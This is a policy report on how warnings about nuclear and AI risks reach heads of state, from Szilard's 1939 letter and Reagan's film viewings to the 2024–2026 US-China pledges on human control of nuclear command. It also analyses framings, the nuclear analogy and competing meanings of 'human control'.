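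This is a good reason to doubt that governments have overlooked the connection, but it doesn't show that they have analysed it well. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was also classified, which made its mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. Legislators without access can't tell whether a risk is missing from a public assessment because officials judged it small, thought it too sensitive or never examined it. Former officials are better placed to judge, and almost none of those who discussed the matter in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey thought the US government was ready to manage AI in nuclear systems.

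## How the risks are presented to heads of state

Leaders don't have time to read every assessment their officials write, so they learn about catastrophic risks from a letter, a short briefing or, occasionally, a film. Scientists and officials have used all of these since 1939. The best evidence of what an appeal changed comes from the diaries some leaders kept and from notes taken at their meetings. Memories recorded years later are weaker evidence, because people who know the outcome tend to remember the earlier events as neater than they were.

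### Szilard's letter and his petition

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, after consulting his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August. It warned that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that the United States start its own nuclear programme. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered the letter in October.

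The documented result of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was a government committee to find out whether nuclear weapons were feasible. The Manhattan Project, which people often credit to the letter, began about three years later and for other reasons, among them British research.

Szilard tried again in July 1945. Seventy scientists on the project signed his petition, which asked President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before telling Japan the terms of surrender and letting it accept or refuse them. They sent it up the chain of command, but it never reached him. A famous signature and a personal visit had worked better in 1939, but Szilard was then asking a president to begin something cheap. Now he was asking one to interrupt an enormous project that was about to succeed.

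### What Reagan watched

*WarGames* is a 1983 film in which a teenage hacker breaks into a military computer and an AI nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to the Reagan Library. His *Diary Entry* for that weekend (1983) describes what he did but does not mention the film.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), which draws on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that Reagan asked at a White House meeting a few days later whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later he learned that the problem was much worse than he thought. In The Washington Times (2018), a man who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan said *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking in office.

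The policy that supposedly followed is well documented. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), issued that September, begins with a more mundane reason for the policy, the rapid spread of microelectronics. The CIA's catalogue dates a similar text, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, to September 1983, only three months after the screening. The timing is consistent with Kaplan's story but doesn't prove it. If officials needed only a week to answer the president, some of them must already have known about the weakness, and the film's contribution would have been to make the president want to hear about it.

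The evidence is better for *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. After watching a tape of it on 10 October 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The library's list omits this viewing and the diary omits *WarGames*, so a film's absence from either source is only weak evidence that Reagan didn't see it.

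The film had plainly shaken Reagan, but he fitted it to what he already believed. His next thought was that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. By 18 November he was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was due on television straight after the broadcast, and Reagan planned for the administration to "take it over" and present the film as a reason to continue its policy. About 100 million Americans watched the film two days later.

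The entry for 18 November also describes a "most sobering" briefing by the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the nuclear attack plan. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. He and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. It is unclear from the diary whether the film, the briefing or his worry about Soviet fears explains his later interest in arms control.

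Reagan also had plenty of information. According to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*, the papers for his first full briefing on the war plans, in February 1982, predicted up to 80 million American losses after a Soviet attack. The film added no facts to that, but it may have made the number easier to feel. Slovic and Lin's work on psychic numbing explains why this is difficult.

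### Nuclear winter and Gorbachev

In 1983 American and Soviet scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, bring freezing temperatures in summer and ruin harvests far from the fighting. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) claims that this theory helped end the arms race of the 1980s. Robock published some of the early research, and he and his colleagues write that they are proud of their role, so they aren't neutral. Their main evidence is one quotation each from the American and Soviet leaders.

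Reagan discussed nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985. He recalled a year in the 1800s when there was no summer because of a volcanic eruption, and thought that a nuclear winter was possible. The interview is a record from the time, but it shows only that he had heard of the theory and took it seriously. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, quotes him calling nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Within his government, the Defense Nuclear Agency gave a briefing on "atmospheric trauma" in 1984, and a study by several agencies in 1988 projected severe disruption to food supplies. Yet when the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* appeared in 1985, a spokesman for the civil defence agency admitted that the agency had not examined the long-range implications.

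In 2000, 15 years after he took power, Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". The Black Vault's copy of *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a declassified American intelligence report from December 1984, shortly before he became leader, says that Soviet leaders' private views of the subject "are not known". The CIA's copy adds that Soviet research was unconvincing and derived almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. That research could still have influenced Gorbachev, and it could have reached him through the scientist Yevgeny Velikhov. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, a participant's recollection, places Velikhov in Gorbachev's inner circle of advisers.

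In Soviet records, nuclear winter appears to have been one influence among several. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* quotes a 1994 interview in which Gorbachev said that he already knew the report on nuclear winter when he received the nuclear button. He recalled that some of the reformers he brought into nuclear policy had known the figures all along but were shocked at having to sign the documents themselves.

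Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's plans for reform at home. The Soviet Union couldn't modernise its economy while matching every American weapon. The Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 confronted the leadership with a real nuclear disaster, and before the Reykjavik summit that October Gorbachev warned his colleagues of an arms race "beyond our capabilities". Zubok finds that the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the climate models can't have been the source of that idea.

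The theory of nuclear winter probably strengthened the case of leaders who already wanted to cut their arsenals. Two quotations, one from long afterwards, can't support a stronger claim. Martin (1988) argued in *Nuclear winter* that both the theory's supporters and its critics had political uses for it at the time.

Nuclear winter research may have had more effect on governments without nuclear weapons. Robock and colleagues presented newer research at three intergovernmental conferences in 2013 and 2014, each with diplomats from more than 100 countries. According to the scientists, many of the diplomats learned there that a war on the other side of the world could starve their own people. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. A government with no warheads can accept such a warning with very little effect on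 its own defence.

### How warnings about AI reach leaders

The best-known open letter on AI is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The brevity helped people with different views to sign, but it also limited what a president could learn from the letter. The sentence lists AI and nuclear war separately, so a president who read it would not learn that one might make the other more likely, or what to do about either.

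Letters in 2026 went further. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial by Daryl Kimball, quotes one from July in which leading technologists warned that automated AI research could take AI "beyond our ability to understand or control". The same month, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome to governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The Rome appeal is narrower than the 2023 statement, and a defence minister could act on it.

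Closed briefings bring experts closer to the people who decide. Hinton briefed members of Congress in September 2026. In private, legislators can ask naive questions and admit doubts, but outsiders can't check what the expert claimed or whether anyone changed their mind. Historians had to wait for the papers on Reagan's 1982 briefing to be declassified.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, in about as public a briefing as possible. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto a resolution, so agreement there would matter a great deal. The two executives' commercial interests make their warnings harder to judge. Warning about their own products could cost them money, so they deserve a hearing. But the warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, and strict rules might suit companies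 that are already ahead.

Former leaders have less to gain from promoting their warnings. The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, campaign on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They know what it is like to receive such warnings in office, and they can get a meeting with a president. But they no longer hold power, and a serving leader may discount advice from people who don't have to face the next election or crisis.

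Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, spent much of his last decade on AI. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In October 2023, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China should start talking about AI arms control. He had met Xi Jinping in Beijing that July, and few people could put the same argument to both governments. Kissinger drew both his authority and his main comparisons from the nuclear diplomacy of the 1970s. Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI a month after the article appeared. Officials prepare summits for months, and the public record doesn't show what either leader took from Kissinger, so it is unclear whether he influenced the agreement.

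### Five frames

Suppose an intelligence agency tells a president that a Chinese company has automated most of its AI research. One adviser says China is about to win, another says the company may lose control of its systems, and a third says Beijing should promise to keep AI away from its missiles. All three accept the report but frame it differently, and each frame makes some policies seem natural and others irrelevant.

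| Frame | Draws attention to | Tends to leave out | Policies it supports | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new nuclear weapon | Destructive power, rivalry between states | Civilian uses, private companies, easy copying | Inspections, treaties, control of chips | Arms control scholars, some AI executives |
| A race to be won | The cost of coming second | Accidents that would hurt the winner too | Faster development, export controls | American hawks, parts of the industry |
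| A shared danger | Harm to every country | Who would gain from limits, who would enforce them | Joint limits, pauses, incident warnings | Scientists, AI executives, the Elders |
| Human control | The decision to launch | The information behind that decision | A pledge that people decide | Arms controllers, many governments |
| Managed competition | Rivalry with limits | What to do if the rival refuses limits | Export controls together with crisis talks | Jake Sullivan, other centrist officials |

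Szilard's letter to Roosevelt is an early example of presenting a danger as a race. It described the threat of a German bomb, and the obvious response was to build an American one. Advocates of racing for AGI reason in much the same way about China. They may be right about China, but presenting the danger as a race leaves out accidents that would harm both sides.

When one country describes a risk as a shared danger, its rivals can suspect it of trying to protect its own lead. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. A proposal today for everyone to slow down AI would also keep the leading country ahead. An American president might sincerely describe it as a way to protect humanity, and Chinese officials might still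 ask why the United States was calling for restraint while it was ahead.

Human control is much easier to agree on. Kimball thinks the principle is necessary but insufficient, because governments have no common definition of it and no way to hold one another to account. He worries that commanders under pressure will choose from responses drawn up by software, and that AI-guided weapons may hit nuclear facilities in a conventional war. In both cases a person could still make the final decision. He therefore proposes that nuclear states also build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to stop AI from taking escalatory steps, give up plans for prompt retaliation, and agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

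Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls his approach "managed competition". In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he said he wanted the United States and China to "compete like hell" with enough guardrails to prevent conflict. He regards the rivalry as a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain will end. He also fears that Pentagon bureaucracy is slowing the adoption of AI while China's armed forces may be better placed to use it, so his approach includes a good deal of racing. It appeals to a president because it is close to existing policy and requires nothing heroic. Its weakness is that it treats the rivalry as survivable, which a few years of intense competition might not be if AI research accelerates as quickly as some researchers expect.

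### Where the nuclear analogy holds and fails

The comparison with nuclear weapons has influenced more proposals than any other. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison to draw lessons for governing AI. Scholars usually justify it on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to national strategy and could do harm on a global scale. They also list many differences. AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Private companies lead in AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. People still disagree about how dangerous AI is, but everybody could see what had happened to Hiroshima in 1945.

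How well the analogy works depends on which episode of nuclear history a speaker has in mind.

| Episode | Lesson that scholars draw for AI | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Secrets leak, so don't leave safety research until the last moment | Private companies hold most of the secrets |
| The Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead | No disaster like Hiroshima has created the same urgency |
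| Control of uranium and plutonium | Control advanced chips, which few companies can make | Chips aren't radioactive, and anyone can copy a trained model |
| Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Set standards and check that states keep to them | Software is harder to monitor and changes quickly |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Powers agree once both feel vulnerable | They share no idea of what stability in AI would mean |

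The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is partly right for chips. Weapons-grade material is hard to make and possible to track, so inspectors concentrate on it. Advanced chips similarly come from a few suppliers, and a government can count them more easily than it can judge an algorithm. Some scholars in the review argue that focusing on hardware could make verification about as hard as it was in nuclear arms control, and so manageable. But once a company has used its chips to train a model, a thief can copy the model onto a disk, which is impossible with a bomb.

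Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between nuclear weapons and AI have missed much of the analogy's value, because three of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. It supplies concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. It provides warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because serious people in the 1940s offered to hand the most powerful weapon in the world to an international body. On this view, finding out that an "IAEA for AI" wouldn't work is a useful result.

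This defence of the analogy works well in a seminar, although Hatz's method favours it somewhat. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, and scholars who think the comparison useless have little reason to write one. A president also hears the analogy without its qualifications. Told in a half-hour meeting that AI is "like nuclear weapons", a president may remember that the first country to build the bomb came out of the war as a superpower, and conclude that AI calls for a Manhattan Project. Another may remember that the world nearly ended in 1962, and conclude that it calls for a hotline. An adviser can make such a misunderstanding less likely by naming the episode and the lesson they have in mind.

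Another difficulty, according to Hatz, is that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant historical period may shift before researchers finish studying it. Early studies looked mostly at the 1940s, while recent ones look at later treaties and inspections.

### The Doomsday Clock

On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Manhattan Project scientists helped found the magazine in 1945, and it introduced the Clock in 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the time each year to express its overall opinion of the risks from nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and other technologies, including AI. It first consults a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

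Critics, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, rightly object that the Doomsday Clock isn't a measurement. In 1991 it stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times as far away as 85 seconds, but nobody has shown that the world was twelve times as safe. It stayed at seven minutes through the Cuban missile crisis because the crisis ended before the Bulletin could react. A single time also can't show which danger has changed, and the hands wouldn't move if nuclear risk fell by as much as the risk from AI rose.

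The Doomsday Clock has been remarkably good at getting attention because it reduces a long argument about several technologies to something that fits in a headline, but a president shouldn't use it to choose between spending money on missiles and on AI. The statement published with it is more useful to a government. In it, the board describes AI partly as a danger that makes others worse, because false information could undermine the public debate needed to deal with nuclear war or pandemics. The board also asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control.

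The board also blames a "failure of leadership", accuses the three powers of aggression and nationalism, and tells citizens to insist on change. That language suits an appeal to voters, who can put pressure on a government. A leader who reads it is being asked to take advice from people who have just called him part of the problem, so a private briefer would probably leave it out.

### "Super intelligence"

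Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" and used the term in his address to the UN in September 2026. After Xi's state visit that month, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the American claim that both leaders had agreed to use the new name instead of "artificial intelligence".

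According to Reuters' coverage of the summit, the Chinese government said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement referred instead to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The difference could matter, because specialists already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. If an American official promises that his country will lead the world in super intelligence, he may mean better chatbots and more data centres, but a Chinese analyst who knows the technical literature could take the promise as a plan for the kind of decisive advantage that might provoke a war. Someone used to the administration's vocabulary could likewise misread the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence as a call to ban AI itself, which almost nobody has proposed.

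The incident channel has a similar problem. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an SI incident. The term could cover a swarm of agents breaking into a company, a faulty warning system or a theft of model weights. The two governments will need to agree on a list of such cases before a duty officer can know when to call, and they currently disagree about what to call the technology.

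A grander term doesn't necessarily lead to more ambitious policy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". People can use a term that suggests historic importance to present AI either as a race or as a shared danger, and in Washington they seem to do both.

### Does framing change officials' minds?

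To test this properly, a researcher would give officials the same facts in different, randomly assigned frames and compare the policies they support. Such experiments are hard to run on elites. If about half of officials favour a policy, a researcher needs roughly 390 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Comparing all five frames would take almost 2,000 officials, and few organisations could persuade that many to take part.

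The closest evidence is Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment with British MPs, who were less willing to defy a Russian nuclear threat when a computer controlled the launch. This shows that describing a danger differently can change how legislators respond. But the experiment isn't a pure test of framing, because an automated threat really is different from one that a person controls. It also didn't cover races or shared dangers.

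Slovic and Lin's experiments are closer to a pure test of framing, because support for a nuclear strike on Iran depended on how they presented the options, even though the strikes were the same. But the participants were members of the public. Officials might be harder to sway, because they know the subject and have colleagues to argue with. They might also be more stubborn without being more accurate. Reagan had ample information, and he still turned a film by people he considered opponents into an argument for his own policy.

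That example suggests a limit to what experiments can show. Participants usually read one message and answer immediately. A president hears several framings over months, from advisers who disagree, and already has a policy to defend. A ten-point effect in a survey could disappear under those conditions, or it could decide a close argument during a crisis.

### Fatalism, racing and the reply

One objection to frightening leaders is that alarm produces fatalism and so does more harm than good. Sagan (1983), one of the scientists who developed the nuclear winter theory, observed that most people put nuclear war out of their minds because there seems to be nothing they can do about it. He suspected that policymakers were sometimes tempted to do the same, and thought they had an extra reason to, because a finding that nuclear war could end civilisation would be a rebuke to everyone who had helped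 to build the arsenals.

In the other version, alarm produces racing. Suppose a leader values winning at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race in which neither side pulls ahead at 2, falling behind at 0, and an AI disaster at −10. Disaster is possible only if somebody races. The leader is sure that the rival will race, and scientists put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent whatever the leader does. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and holding back alone is worth −2. If the scientists raise their estimate to 50 per cent, these values fall to −4 and −5. Both options are worse, but racing is still the better choice because the chance of disaster is the same either way.

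Evidence that joining the race would itself add to the danger could change the leader's mind. In the example, holding back alone becomes better if joining would raise the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to more than 33 per cent. A credible way of getting the rival to stop could also change the leader's mind, since mutual restraint is worth 3. A warning that offers neither may make the leader hurry.

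People who defend alarm can point to the precedents. The 1939 letter warned of a rival and proposed a weapons programme in response. Nuclear winter was a danger from the weapons themselves, including one's own, so building more of them was no protection. Warnings of it reached a Soviet leader who already had reasons to negotiate and an American president who was willing to meet him. If the story about *WarGames* is true, a frightened president asked his officials a question they could answer, and they had a problem to fix.

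The precedents are few, and other events may also have affected the outcome in each case, but they support Sagan's point that people look away when they see nothing they can do. The signatories of 2023 described an enormous danger and asked only that the world treat it as a priority. Kimball asks for firebreaks and a formal commitment to human control, which a government could start on within a year. A sceptic may find these steps too small for a threat to civilisation, so an adviser who wants a president to act will have to explain why they are still worth taking.

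## What heads of state have agreed about AI and nuclear weapons

Leaders have found it fairly easy to promise that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Several governments have made some version of that promise since 2022, alongside more general promises to avoid nuclear war. None of these promises is a treaty, so no inspector checks them and a new government can drop them.

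| Date | Parties | Main commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | China, France, Russia, UK, US | A nuclear war "must never be fought" | Joint statement, nothing on AI |
| 2022 | France, UK, US | Human control of actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions | National policy and a joint paper |
| November 2024 | China, US | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Summit understanding |
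| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly | Attention to the risks of AI in NC3 | Non-binding resolution |
| September 2026 | China, US | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Separate national texts |
| November 2026 | China, Russia, US | A dialogue on nuclear risks | Joint statement |
| November 2026 | China, US | Humans involved in all military decisions | One American official's spoken account |

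### The statements of 2022

On 3 January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had first endorsed that sentence in 1985. The 2022 statement did not mention AI, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan took no part in it. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It has not used a nuclear weapon there, but nobody can show that the statement influenced this.

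The first pledges to limit the role of machines in nuclear decisions came later in the year. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That summer, Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

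The word "informing" makes this commitment unusually broad, because early warning and crisis advice both inform a president's decision. A warning system that ran without people would be hard to reconcile with that wording. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and a posture review is the policy of one administration.

### Biden and Xi in Lima

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). This is narrower than the American, British and French wording because it covers the decision but not what informs it. John Shanahan, a retired American general, reads the agreement slightly more broadly, as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch (*Artificial Intelligence and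 Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025).

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the sentence took "a year of grinding diplomacy". It took that long even though neither government appears to want to do what the sentence rules out. Part of the reason may be that China was avoiding all nuclear talks. The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

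The four states that made the 2022 and 2024 pledges own 6,257 of the world's 12,187 warheads, or 51 per cent, by SIPRI's count, and Russia owns most of the rest.

Little followed at first. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS reports that the leaders did not discuss it in depth. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) points out with some exasperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous official round was in May 2024.

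### The vote at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Well over 100 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

The American vote does not necessarily contradict the 2022 pledge, because the resolution covered the whole command system, where both countries want to use AI, and not just the launch decision. A government can sincerely intend to keep people in charge of launching and still want no limits on using AI for warning and planning. Nuclear powers also rarely welcome guidance about their weapons from states that have none. Either motive would fit the vote, and so would a dislike of UN rules on AI. Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology,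 according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### The two texts of September 2026

The United States and China gave different accounts of what they agreed on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the American account, they will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November 2026, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the US administration's name for AI). According to the Chinese account, they can continue an existing dialogue, "exchange views on [AI's] risks and benefits" and work together to stop people misusing AI.

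The phrase about risks and benefits is almost identical in the American and Chinese texts, so officials had probably settled it in advance. Elsewhere, each government seems to have stressed what it wanted. War on the Rocks quotes the deadline and the incident channel from the American text and the sentence "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese one.

That sentence is broader and vaguer than the 2024 pledge because it isn't about nuclear weapons or even armed forces. War on the Rocks notes that China considers AI's risks to the party and the regime as well as to international security, so a Chinese official might count political control of chatbots as human control. Beijing's public comments afterwards were about opportunity as much as danger, as reflected in the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

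The channel is the more practical of the two results, although the White House has yet to define an SI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. The channel's main American sponsor is the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At a meeting with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng before the summit, Bessent proposed a way of notifying the other side of AI incidents. Both men also handle trade. Because economic officials negotiated the channel, it may work better for a cyberattack on a bank than for a problem with a missile warning system, at least until the armed forces join.

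### Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held their countries' first three-way summit. In a joint statement they repeated the sentence about nuclear war and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They gave no timetable and no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Arms Control Association lists the other main points as UN reform, petroleum production and criticism of the International Criminal Court, and its summary includes no commitment on AI.

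There was one faint sign of movement on warheads. In remarks that Xinhua released beforehand, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* still describes that condition as China's position. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons. That cut would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still nearly three times China's. It is unclear whether anyone made such an offer or Trump was summarising an old argument.

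Days later, Bessent alone made a larger claim about AI. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement he described.

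If the two leaders meant Bessent's sentence literally, it would go much further than anything earlier. Its first half would apply even to a warship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, where waiting for a person to decide could sink the ship. It would also conflict with existing American policy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not a person in every decision, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The second half is easier to accept, but somebody would have to define which actions are major.

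Trump seems not to have tried to define AI safeguards with Xi. He told reporters that the two liked the idea of safeguards "on a minimal basis", but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz. Xinhua's version supports Bessent only in part. In it, Xi told Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", again without mentioning military decisions. For now, Bessent's account is best treated as a report of a friendly conversation that neither Chinese nor American planners could rely on.

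The November deadline for the dialogue was also close by then. The reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents discussing AI themselves but don't mention a session of the dialogue.

### Russia's position

Putin said after the summit that the three leaders had discussed threats from AI and broadly agreed that some uses of it need attention. He also played down the meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports him saying that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, and Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission* reports him saying that the three had not agreed to meet regularly. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised working-level coordination. Kang reports that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for all three countries.

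Russia has therefore joined the two general statements against nuclear war, but none of the pledges on human control. This doesn't mean it plans to let a computer launch its missiles. Even Perimeter, its Cold War retaliation system, left the last step to a person. But Russia's absence matters because it has the largest arsenal and may have more reason than the United States to automate retaliation. Its absence also gives the United States and China an excuse to keep their own pledges brief.

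Governments have hardly any forum for changing this. American and Russian officials met three times during the Biden administration to discuss strategic stability, before the United States broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could replace those talks, if it happens.

### What "human control" could mean

Everyone in these negotiations uses the phrase "human control", but it can describe very different arrangements. The table lists a weak and a strong reading of it at each stage of a nuclear decision.

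| Stage | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An officer passes on the computer's alarm | Officers check the alarm against a sensor that the same software doesn't process |
| Advice | An adviser presents options that software has drafted | Planners also prepare their own, and can explain what the software left out |
| Decision | The president approves or refuses | The president also has the time and information to doubt the advice, and can choose to wait |
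| Launch | Software sends the order once the president has approved it | Crews confirm the order and carry it out by hand |
| Further strikes | A plan runs until somebody stops it | Each new strike needs a new decision |

The Biden-Xi wording applies only to the third row, and a government could comply with it under the weak reading. Perimeter would arguably comply, since an official in a bunker still had to act. So would a process in which one program misreads a satellite image, a second turns the mistake into three options for retaliation, and a president picks the middle one. A person would have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the programs' output had determined nearly everything that mattered.

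Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point about conventional targeting at a congressional hearing in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. The person pressing it may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge the machine. Joseph Chapa, a former officer, wanted to know whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards. Military Times reports both remarks in the context of conventional strikes, where armed forces can study their mistakes and improve. An audit after a nuclear launch would come too late, so engineers would have to learn from exercises and false alarms.

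AI could also give people more control by leaving them more time to decide. Suppose missiles will land in 20 minutes, officers need ten to assess the warning, and the launch order takes five. The president then has five minutes to decide. If software did the officers' work in one minute, the president would have 14, but fewer people would have checked the assessment. A sensible rule might use some of the saved time for a second, independent assessment.

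For this reason, few specialists want to remove AI from the command system altogether. An article from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a complete ban unrealistic. It suggests that both countries also consider the benefits of AI and look for red lines they could both accept. This is reasonable, but red lines for warning and advice will be much harder to write than one for launch, which only has to require that a person decide. Requiring a person to understand how a warning was produced raises the question of how well they must understand it.

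### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

The most developed attempt at such red lines comes from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have run since 2019. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), an American participant, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese participant, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, each set out steps for the two governments. They published shortly before the September summit, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarises their proposals.

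Sisson proposes that only people be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell any of these from an attack the other government had ordered.

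Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the term for different degrees of autonomy. His other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents.

The limit on cyberattacks is the best of these ideas because it deals with a route to war that the existing pledges don't cover. However, a person could still order an intrusion into nuclear networks, and the victim might mistake it for the start of a first strike no matter who ordered it. Banning all such attacks would be safer, but spies would object because the same intrusions can collect intelligence. A ban would also need a list of the systems it protects. Jiang (2026) observes elsewhere that satellite internet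 has blurred the line between space and cyberspace, and that an attack on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command. Many of those satellites also have civilian or conventional military users.

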